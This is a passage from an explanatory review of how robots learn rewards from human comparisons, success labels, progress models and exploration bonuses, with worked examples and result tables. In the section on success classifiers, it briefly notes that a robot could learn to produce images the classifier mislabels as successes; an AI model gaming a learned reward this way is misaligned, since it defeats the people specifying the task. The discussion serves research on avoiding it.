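$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

Here θ\* is a starting set of weights, and the matrix *A* determines how each number in *z* changes them. To find θ\* and *A*, the program trains the network on eight comparisons, records how its weights change, and keeps the main directions of change.

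The program represents its belief about *z* as a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with mean μ. It updates this belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Each answer *y*, coded as 1 or 0, acts as a measurement:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K\,(y - \hat{y})$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted chance of that answer, and the gain *K* is larger when the program is more uncertain. A surprising answer therefore changes the belief more than an expected one. The program can draw 100 networks from the belief to calculate information gain, without training each one separately. It also learns from each new answer without retraining on the old ones, which made it about five times as fast as an ensemble in the researchers' tests.

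### When random questions do as well

These methods do not always beat random selection. Shin and colleagues tested active learning on recorded robot data, so they could show people old clips but the robot could not collect new ones. They found many standard tasks unsuitable for the test, because a policy trained with a constant reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward. Five tasks passed their check. The results below are averages of three runs, scaled so that 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches a random policy. "Dropout" switches off random parts of a single network, as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation.

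| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random questions on four of the five tasks, but random questions did best on merging traffic. Dropout did worse than random questions in nine of its ten results, so choosing questions using a poor estimate of uncertainty can be worse than choosing them at random. With only three runs per result, chance could explain some of the differences. The simulated teacher also never made a mistake, which may have favoured disagreement because that method ignores how hard a question is.

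Zhou and Biyik compared active and random questions using five ways of representing the belief, on 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions per task and a pool of 150,000 candidate pairs. They scored how quickly each reward model learned to predict new answers, based on the area under its learning curve. Choosing questions by information gain raised the score by 0.12 for an ensemble but by only 0.01 for PreferenceEKF, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two other methods gained 0.03 and 0.04, and dropout did slightly worse with active questions than with random ones.

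PreferenceEKF with random questions still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with actively chosen ones. In these tests, a better way of learning from answers therefore raised scores more than a better way of choosing questions. Active selection did not improve PreferenceEKF when the researchers chose questions by disagreement instead of information gain.

They also tried real people's answers from an existing crowdsourced dataset, and actively chosen questions did not beat random ones for any of the five methods. They suggest that the dataset combined answers from people with different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. People's mistakes may also have followed a different pattern from the one the methods assumed. Shin and colleagues got somewhat more encouraging results in a pilot study with six people. Ensemble disagreement worked best for teaching a goal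 in the medium maze, although the program could choose only from questions those people had already answered.

Active selection relies on the robot's current belief, so it can choose poor questions when that belief is inaccurate, particularly after only a few answers. Random selection doesn't depend on that belief, and it may be good enough when the recorded clips are varied and most pairs are informative. The case for active selection is stronger when informative pairs are rare, as in the lava grids, where random comparisons seldom involved touching lava.

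### Missing and neglected features

Choosing good questions will not help if the reward model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a person wants drawers opened quietly, but the reward model includes only speed. In the recorded clips, the faster pull is noisier 90% of the time, so the person picks the slower clip in about 18 of 20 pairs. If the robot's only hypotheses are "prefers fast" and "prefers slow", and it assumes that answers are right 90% of the time, it will calculate odds of 9¹⁶ to 1 in favor of "prefers slow". It will then open even a silent drawer needlessly slowly. More answers of the same kind will raise the odds further, and active selection will avoid questions about speed because the robot already treats that preference as settled.

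Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that robots will inevitably encounter features that nobody programmed. Their robot learns a neural reward model directly from states, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects. It compares each demonstration or correction with slightly altered versions of it, and treats the person's version as better. To choose which comparisons to ask about, it calculates information gain from an ensemble of three networks.

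In simulation, the robot had to carry a cup of coffee either close to a table or around a laptop. After two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, it did about as well without a list of the relevant features as a method that started with a complete one. The experiment did not test an incomplete list. A neural network can still confuse speed with noise if the two always occur together in the clips or if the robot cannot hear.

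The person teaching may also neglect a feature that is on the list. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. If the robot takes its initial belief from those demonstrations, it may wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter, and then have to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, discards what it learned about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about those.

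The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. It then interprets the answer with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that has a separate rationality parameter β*ₗ* for each feature *l*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l\,(\Phi_l(A) - \Phi_l(B))}}$$

Setting β*ₗ* to zero for every other feature tells the robot that those features did not affect the choice.

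In simulations with a robot arm, the trajectories the robot judged best earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten when it used the corrected starting belief than when it used standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups. Explanations helped less consistently. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others.

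Twelve people then taught the robot to carry coffee in simulation, answering ten questions per task. The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer. The researchers specified which features the teaching had neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself. They also told participants what to care about. One participant liked balancing all the features, and another was unsure how much to prioritise the one the robot had named.

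### Clips that look the same

Even a well-chosen question fails if the person can't see the difference between the clips. Standard information gain only partly accounts for this, because the Bradley–Terry model treats a hard-to-see difference, such as a crack slowly forming in a handle, as a small difference in reward.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, study this problem with a vision-language model answering in place of a person. The model can decline to answer when it sees no clear difference, but each attempt still costs computing time. A small additional network therefore looks at the two clips and predicts the chance *D* that the model will answer. It learns from the model's past responses and keeps updating as the robot's behaviour changes. The program scores each pair as

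$$\text{score} = D \times \text{information gain}$$

Suppose one pair would provide 0.5 bits but has a 20% chance of getting an answer, while another would provide 0.3 bits and has a 90% chance. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.27, so the program prefers the second pair. It then selects a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs to avoid asking about the same difference repeatedly.

On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR reached an average success rate of about 88%, compared with 65% for the best earlier method that used a vision-language model. For opening a drawer, the rates were 87% and 11%. Question selection was only part of the change, because SPEAR also has the vision-language model write a rough reward function, which guides the robot's first attempts so that the clips show some progress on the task. Wu and colleagues report that both parts were necessary. They also ran SPEAR on a real Mobile ALOHA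 robot, which learned three tasks.

The same scoring rule could work with people if the robot recorded which pairs they skipped. People who must always choose would be harder to model, because a guess looks the same as a considered answer.

### Starting from earlier tasks

A robot can also ask fewer questions if it starts with a narrower belief. If it has learned from other tasks that only 1,000 of a million possible reward functions are plausible, and those 1,000 are equally likely, it starts with about 10 bits less uncertainty and needs at least ten fewer perfect answers.

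Hejna and Sadigh (2022) apply this idea to neural networks in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. They train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, using meta-learning to find starting weights that the robot can adapt to a new task with only a few answers. On Meta-World, this cut the answers needed for a new task by a factor of 20. The same reduction would cut 5,000 answers to 250. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, a person would then spend about 12 to 21 minutes answering instead of several hours.

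The saving is measured only in answers about the new task, so it is most valuable when the robot will learn many related tasks or already has labelled data. The saving also depends on the earlier tasks being a good guide to the new one. A robot that has only learned to move objects quickly may start with a belief that fits a fragile object badly, and need extra answers to correct it.

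## Success-or-failure labels in real-robot training

In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that most robot learning systems rely on a signal at the end of each attempt that shows only whether the task succeeded. A person can supply this label by glancing at the result, without watching two clips, but the robot then has to work out which of its many actions caused the success or failure.

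### Credit for one outcome

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. The arm chose an action ten times a second for up to 10 seconds, so one success label covered as many as 100 actions. Even if the label carries a full bit, spreading it over 100 actions leaves a hundredth of a bit for each. The robot in *π*0.6*, from the company Physical Intelligence, receives 50 motor commands a second and has up to 200 seconds to make an espresso, so one label covers up to 10,000 commands.

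The mistake that causes a failure may also come long before it. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and later struggles to lock it into the espresso machine. If training penalized only the last few actions, the robot would change how it inserts the portafilter but keep the bad grip. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome *credit assignment*.

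A simple solution is to encourage every action in a successful attempt and discourage every action in a failed one. Useful actions appear more often in successes, but the irrelevant ones can take many attempts to average out. Most systems instead learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the robot will collect from a given point onwards.

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward *r* is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Training moves each estimate towards a target that depends on the next step:

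$$\text{target for } Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the policy would take there. The discount factor γ was 0.97 for the memory card. At first, only the final push that seats the card has a target of 1. Once *Q* has learned this, the action before it gets a target of 0.97, and the one before that gets 0.94. If the robot aligns the card but then tilts it and fails, the aligning action still earns credit, provided other attempts succeeded from the same position.

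Discounting also rewards speed. A success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and a success after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08. The robot can therefore learn to work faster from a label that records only whether it finished the task.

### Making success common enough

A robot has to complete a task before a success label can give credit to the earlier steps. Suppose a task has four stages and a robot moving at random has a 10% chance of getting through each. It will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts, and each label will carry about 0.0015 bits of information on average. If a person guides the robot through the first three stages, it will succeed about once in ten attempts, and each label will carry up to 0.47 bits on average.

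HIL-SERL uses human help in this way:

1. A person steers the arm through the task about ten times and presses a button to mark when it is complete. This takes around five minutes and yields about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a classifier to recognise success from camera images.
2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the classifier supplies the reward. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, then returns control to the robot.
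4. The program keeps updating *Q* and the policy. It draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the recorded practice.

The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this inflates the value function's estimates. The function then assigns high values to early states that may lead to success only when a person takes over.

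In most of these tasks, the person doesn't label each practice attempt. The original labels carried at most about 1,200 bits of information about the person's goal. The classifier's outputs on new images add no information about that goal, but they help the robot learn which actions achieve it.

The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, which may not be enough when they label every step. If a classifier labeled 1% of failure images as successes, and its errors were independent, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would include a false success. The robot could then learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. Luo and colleagues therefore collected extra examples of such errors for some tasks and added them to the training data.

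### HIL-SERL's results

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks and subtasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours of robot time for all but one, which required two arms to fit a timing belt around pulleys. The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning on six of the tasks.

| Task | Robot time for HIL-SERL | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time per task, imitation | Time per task, HIL-SERL |
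|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block from a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

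For most tasks, the imitation method learned from the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Corrections were impractical for two tasks, so the method instead copied 50 demonstrations for the Jenga task and 200 for the pan task.

A perfect score in 100 trials is consistent with a true success rate of about 97% or higher. The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. Starting positions varied by a few centimetres at most, although the robots coped when people moved the motherboard or forced a gripper open. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured environments and were unsure whether the method would work on much longer tasks. Later systems use similar human help to refine large pretrained robot models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the entire task and for not explicitly addressing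 changes in what the cameras see.

### A label for every action

*π*0.6* starts with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its reward function subtracts 1 for each step and a large penalty for failure. The value function *V* therefore predicts the negative of the number of steps left before success, and gives a very low value when failure looks likely. *V* learns from the recorded result of each attempt, whereas HIL-SERL builds its targets from its own estimate of the next step's value. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that training *V* on recorded results may be less accurate in principle, but found it simple and highly reliable.

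The program then calculates each action's advantage by comparing the value at time *t* with the value 50 steps later:

$$A_t = (\text{reward over the next 50 steps}) + V_{t+50} - V_t$$

Suppose the robot is about to pick up the portafilter and the value is −3,000, which means a predicted 3,000 steps remain. If the value is −2,950 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0, so the robot is progressing as predicted. A firm, straight grip might raise the value to −2,800 in the same 50 steps, giving an advantage of +150. A grip at the wrong angle might lower it to −4,000, giving an advantage of −1,050 before the robot has tried to insert the portafilter.

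The program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions under these labels. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". This method turns one human label per attempt into a yes-or-no label for every action, but the extra labels come from patterns the value function learned across many attempts.

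The binary labels discard the size of the advantage, so the threshold for a positive label matters. Physical Intelligence usually set it so that about 40% of the data from practice attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it counted only the best 10% as positive, because the robot already succeeded after learning from demonstrations but worked slowly.

| Task | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Change in successes per hour |
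|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and failures fell by about half on varied laundry and espresso. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum before practice began, so each success label probably carried well under one bit of information. Most of the improvement was in speed.

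How much a policy gains from the labels also depends on the training method. Physical Intelligence also trained policies on the same laundry data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which copies high-advantage actions more strongly. Neither method improved much on the policy that had learned from demonstrations.

### Judging progress from video

A success label gives feedback only after an attempt ends, so many researchers are training models to estimate from video how much of the task a robot has completed. These models can distinguish a robot that has stalled from one that is undoing its earlier work.

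Zhang and colleagues explain that progress is harder to judge than success because it depends on what has already happened. If the task is to put a cup in a drawer and close it, the drawer is closed at the start and at the end, so a model given only one image can't distinguish them. Video helps, but longer clips make the model less practical to use while the robot is moving.

The easiest way to train a progress model is to estimate progress from time. If a successful demonstration has 100 frames, frame 60 counts as 60% complete, so nobody has to label it. But experts rarely stall or go backwards, and *Yuheng* (2026) notes that models trained this way are too optimistic when a robot does either.

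*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several ways to give models examples of failure or more varied feedback. ReWiND plays recorded attempts backwards to simulate lost progress. VLAC includes examples where the video doesn't match the task. Robometer learns from the progress in each frame and from comparisons between whole attempts. *Dream2Reward* itself uses only successful demonstrations. It predicts how the scene should change next and rewards the robot when the actual change is similar to the prediction.

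Other models judge an attempt only after it ends. *RoboReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to do this for many robots and tasks, and provides a benchmark for comparing such models. A general-purpose model can also estimate progress without further training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt that gives Gemini 3 Pro the previous and current images, with instructions to estimate progress as a percentage and to be conservative when unsure.

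Researchers may test these models by checking whether the scores put video frames in the right order, whether the model recognises success, or whether a robot trained on the scores improves. Zhang and colleagues warn that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

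*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested reward models on about 10,000 recorded attempts from each of four sets of simulated tasks, comparing the models' outputs with the true outcomes. In its training experiments, it turned Robometer's estimated chance of success back into a binary reward, with a cutoff of 85%. The paper emphasises that mistaking failures for successes can train a policy towards the wrong behaviour.

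Failures mislabelled as successes are especially harmful early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, slightly more than half of the attempts labelled as successes are failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, only about 5% are. A model can therefore do well on a balanced test set and still mislead a robot that is just starting to learn.

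Progress models can provide far more frequent feedback than success labels without asking the person for more answers. But this feedback is based on demonstrations and earlier training data, so it may not reflect what the person wants. For example, a progress model could give a high score to a robot that yanks a drawer open, even if the person wants it opened gently.

### What a success label leaves out

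Torne and colleagues (2026) point out that when a robot sets a table, people may care about more than whether everything is in place. They may also care about how the cutlery is arranged, how gently the robot handles fragile plates, how quickly it works, and whether it points a knife at anyone. Designers can measure speed with a clock, but care and style are harder to measure automatically.

One solution is to define success more strictly. Physical Intelligence asked people to judge each attempt on several criteria, then combined their answers into one success label. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. But the combined label doesn't show which criterion the robot failed. Stricter definitions also make success rarer, which can leave the robot with less to learn from. Comparing attempts on each criterion separately avoids both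 problems, and it worked much better than success labels in Torne and colleagues' experiments.

The simplicity of a success label helps when the task has a clear result. Two people will usually agree on whether a memory card is fully in its slot, but they may disagree about which of two failed attempts was better. Researchers can also check a success classifier against images whose correct labels they know, but they have no correct scores for checking a reward model trained on comparisons. Because the robot gets no partial credit, it earns no reward for gripping a drawer handle without finishing the task.

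### Labels, demonstrations and corrections

Luo and colleagues tested how much each source of human feedback contributed by removing some of them on three tasks.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of human data, no success reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

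How much the labels contributed to the result depended on the human help that came with them. On the memory card task, adding a success reward to similar human data raised the success rate from 29% to 100%, but the same reward was useless without human help. Corrections were essential for the dashboard task, where even ten times the usual number of demonstrations produced no successes.

The Jenga task gives the clearest evidence of what success labels can add, because the robot received no corrections and a person labelled each attempt. It practised for 10,000 steps in attempts of 20 steps, so it received about 500 labels, or at most about 500 bits. With those labels and 30 demonstrations, it learned a policy that succeeded in every test, compared with 8% for a policy that imitated 50 demonstrations. The short attempts probably helped, since each label covered only 20 actions.

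The labels' effect is harder to isolate for *π*0.6*. Before the robot practised any of these tasks, its model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Removing the robot's own attempts from the T-shirt and shorts data made the final policy worse, so corrections and demonstrations alone were not enough. In the collar experiment, the success rate reached 97%, which the main text attributes to practice without corrections. However, an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections and about 1,000 by the robot alone, so it is unclear how much the labels achieved by themselves.

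In Physical Intelligence's view, demonstrations introduce a behaviour, corrections improve the strategy, and practice perfects it. The company's robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its actions and through human corrections. The company considers this reasonable when demonstrations have already taught the robot roughly what to do, but sees plenty of room for better exploration.

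## Exploring where the learned reward is uncertain

A robot can only ask for feedback on behaviour it has already produced, and it mostly produces behaviour that its reward model scores highly. An exploration bonus can help by adding reward for visiting states that are new or uncertain.

### How early answers can trap a robot

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer and starts by moving at random. In most early clips it waves above the table. In a few it bumps into the cabinet, so the person prefers the clips without a bump. From these answers, the reward model learns to score waving at 0.2 and positions near the cabinet at −0.5. It has no data on gripping the handle, but it will probably give that a low score too, because the handle is on the cabinet.

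The policy then learns to keep away from the cabinet, so no later clip shows the handle and no answer can correct its score.

Wu and colleagues break this circle with a rough starting reward written by a vision-language model. Christiano and colleagues relied on when they asked questions. For Atari games, they trained the reward model on early comparisons before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour. They also asked more questions early on, and halved the rate each time the robot's total experience doubled. But contractors answered at an uneven pace, and the researchers suspected that this concentrated some answers in narrow parts of the state space. Better timing also does little to change where the robot goes.

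### Spreading out before the first question

In *PEBBLE* (2021), the robot practises before anyone answers a question. During this stage, its only reward is for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th nearest state in the robot's memory. If *k* is 5 and the fifth-nearest state is 2 units away, the robot earns 0.69. If it is 0.1 units away, the robot earns −2.3. The reward in a region falls as the robot visits more states there, so the robot spreads out. Apart from constants, the average of these rewards estimates the entropy of the visited states, which measures how evenly they cover the space.

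The arm in the drawer example would probably touch the handle during this practice, so the first questions could include a clip of that. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, the practice lasted 9,000 steps, which would take a physical arm 15 minutes at ten actions a second.

PEBBLE also recalculates the reward for every step in its memory whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from old attempts again. In simulated locomotion tests, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers, compared with 2,100 for Preference PPO, a version of Christiano's method. Both the practice stage and the reuse of old attempts helped reduce the number of answers.

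But the method still needed as many as 50,000 answers on some Meta-World tasks. At three to five seconds each, those would take a person 42 to 69 hours. One weakness is that the practice stage treats all new states alike. If positions near the handle make up 1% of those the arm can reach, an arm that spreads 9,000 steps evenly across all reachable positions spends only about 90 steps near the handle.

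Other novelty bonuses share this weakness. Some are based on how often the robot has visited a state. Curiosity bonuses use a model trained to predict what will happen next, and reward the robot when the prediction is wrong. A robot could earn such a bonus indefinitely by repeatedly dropping a piece of string, because the string never lands the same way twice. *SOE* (2025) observes that novelty and curiosity bonuses often work poorly on real manipulation tasks, where a robot makes continuous movements and plans several at once. *SOE* instead limits exploration to variations that stay close to useful behaviour for the task.

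### A bonus for disagreement about the reward

Liang and colleagues' method, RUNE, uses the person's answers to decide which states deserve a bonus. It trains an ensemble of three reward models, like those that some programs use to choose questions. If the models disagree about a state, the person has probably given few answers that bear on it. The robot receives

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \bar{r}(s,a) + \lambda_t\,\sigma_r(s,a), \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

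where *r̄* is the average of the three predicted rewards and σ*ᵣ* is their standard deviation. The weight λ*ₜ* starts at 0.05 and shrinks with each training step *t*, so the robot gradually concentrates on the reward it has learned. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates ρ. The fastest halves the bonus every 700 steps or so, and the slowest every 69,000.

Suppose all three models give waving a reward of 0.3, but give touching the handle 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. Both actions average 0.3, but the standard deviation for the handle is 0.41, which adds a bonus of 0.02, so the robot tries the handle. If the handle's average were 0.25, the robot would keep waving, because the bonus would be smaller than the 0.05 gap between the averages. Since the models can only output rewards between −1 and 1, the bonus is always small and matters most when the robot's options look about equally good.

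Liang and colleagues tested the bonus on seven Meta-World tasks. They added it to PEBBLE on six of them and to a PPO-based method for the button press. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training.

| Task | Full number of answers | Full, no bonus | Full, with bonus | Half, no bonus | Half, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
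| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 46% | 64% | 35% | 51% |

On every task, a robot with RUNE's bonus did at least as well with half the answers as a robot without the bonus did with all of them. RUNE also learned faster than PEBBLE did with a state-entropy bonus or either of two curiosity bonuses, although all three helped PEBBLE.

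Each figure averages only five runs, and results sometimes varied widely between runs. For the sweeping task with 10,000 answers and no bonus, the standard deviation was 40 percentage points. Four runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would produce that deviation, so the rise from 80% to 100% with the bonus could reflect a single unlucky run. The pattern across tasks is more convincing, because the bonus raised the average in 12 of the 14 comparisons and the other two were ties at 100%. But Liang and colleagues also tuned the decay rate and reported the best results, which would have favoured the bonus.

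### States that are unfamiliar and preferred

Reward models' predictions can also differ for states that don't matter to the task, such as an arm pointing at the ceiling. RUNE would reward the robot for going to those states, and the person might then have to answer questions about them.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, address this problem by favouring places that feature in the person's preferences but that the robot has seldom visited. For each position *p* of the robot's hand, their program calculates

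$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{f_{\text{visits}}(p)}$$

The top line estimates how densely the preference data cover that position, and the bottom line does the same for the robot's experience. The program rescales the ratio so that the bonus runs from 0 to 1, adds it to the learned reward and reduces its weight over time, as RUNE does. With three possible positions, the calculation might look like this:

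| Position of the hand | Preference density | Visit density | Ratio | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the door lock | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Above the table | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| In a far corner | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ni and colleagues mapped where a robot had been while learning to lock a door. With SENIOR, the robot was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps. With RUNE, it showed no obvious exploration there. A pure novelty bonus would instead send the robot to the far corner, which it has visited least.

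The bonus depends only on the position of the hand, so it is the same whether the drawer beside the hand is open or shut. It also can't identify a promising place until the preference data include clips from nearby, so SENIOR still begins with PEBBLE's practice stage.

SENIOR also chooses questions differently. It discards pairs of clips in which the robot's hand barely moves, then picks pairs whose two clips show the hand moving in different directions. A person should find it easier to compare a hand moving towards the lock with one moving sideways than to compare two hands hovering in almost the same place.

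Ni and colleagues compared the methods on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 answers for four of them and 1,000 for the other two. They also tested RUNE and SENIOR on top of MRN, which adjusts the reward model based on how well the resulting value function fits the person's preferences.

| Method | Average success after 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with RUNE | 56% | 60% |
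| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

SENIOR raised PEBBLE's final success rate by 33 percentage points, while RUNE raised it by 7. RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE at locking a door, succeeding 54% of the time against 82%. The version of SENIOR built on MRN learned that task almost perfectly from 250 answers, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. SENIOR's bonus and its choice of questions each helped alone but worked best together. The choice of questions mattered more for locking the door, and the bonus for pressing a handle.

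The researchers then ran policies on a real UR5 arm, 20 times per task. The MRN version of SENIOR opened a door in 85% of trials and a box in 90%, while the best competing method succeeded in 55% on each task. SENIOR closed the box in 60% of trials, compared with at most 35% for the others. Both SENIOR and one version of RUNE closed the door in every trial.

But all the learning took place in simulators that the researchers had adjusted to match the real set-up, and they used the best policy from several runs of each method. The policies transferred well, but the experiments don't show that a physical robot could explore this way. At ten actions a second, a million steps would take about 28 hours, not counting time to reset the door.

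### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

RUNE and SENIOR give a bonus for states the robot has reached, and the policy learns from experience to seek out similar ones. A robot that can predict the effects of its actions can instead head for an uncertain state it has never visited.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies of three models. The reward models learn from the person's comparisons, the dynamics models predict the next state, and the value models estimate the reward available later. At each step, the program imagines 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions and scores each one:

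$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\bar{r}_t + \lambda_r \sigma_{r,t} + \lambda_d \sigma_{d,t}\big) + \gamma^H \big(\bar{Q}_H + \lambda_q \sigma_{q,H}\big)$$

*H* is the number of imagined actions, and γ discounts later rewards. The averages *r̄* and *Q̄* raise the score of sequences that the robot expects to go well. The σ terms raise the score for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and the program tunes their weights λ automatically. The program generates new sequences around the best ones and repeats this six times. The robot then takes the first action of the final sequence and plans again from the new state. Once it has asked all the questions it is allowed, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

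On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 answers each, UBP2 scored 76.1, compared with 62.6 for a version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty, 61.6 for MRN and 60.8 for RUNE. These scores are success rates averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. UBP2 had the highest score on nine of the ten tasks. For opening a drawer, it scored 77.7 and RUNE scored 35.9.

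Nabail and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. All but the last version below kept UBP2's rule for choosing questions, which favours clips with high or uncertain predicted rewards.

| Uncertainty that earns credit in planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and value | 76.1 |
| Dynamics and value | 75.5 |
| Reward and dynamics | 74.3 |
| Reward and value | 69.8 |
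| Value only | 72.5 |
| Dynamics only | 70.8 |
| Reward only | 67.7 |
| None, without the rule for choosing questions | 62.6 |

Removing reward uncertainty lowered the score by 0.6 points, while removing uncertainty about the dynamics lowered it by 6.3. Of the three kinds of uncertainty, reward uncertainty was also the least useful on its own. With five runs per task, some of these differences could be due to chance. The value models also learn from the predicted rewards, so their uncertainty probably includes some uncertainty about the reward. Even so, the results suggest that a robot gains more from exploring where it can't predict the effects of its actions than only where it is unsure what the person wants.

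The advantage may be smaller when a robot has to learn from images. UBP2 was tested on two simulated locomotion tasks with image input. On one, it did about as well as the version without uncertainty. On the other, it beat that version but did worse than methods that do not plan.

### When the reward models agree on a mistake

Disagreement is a useful guide only if the models disagree when they are wrong. In the opening example, all three reward models would learn from the same clips of the arm bumping into the cabinet, so they might score the handle at −0.5, −0.5 and −0.45. RUNE's bonus would then be about 0.001, far too small to send the arm back to the cabinet.

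Models can also agree by chance. If the answers give no indication of whether a state is good or bad, and each model settles on one or the other at random, three models will all agree a quarter of the time, but seven will all agree only once in 64. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE learned about equally fast with three, five or seven models, which suggests that chance agreement was not the main problem. Adding models would not help with a mistake that they all learn from the same misleading clips.

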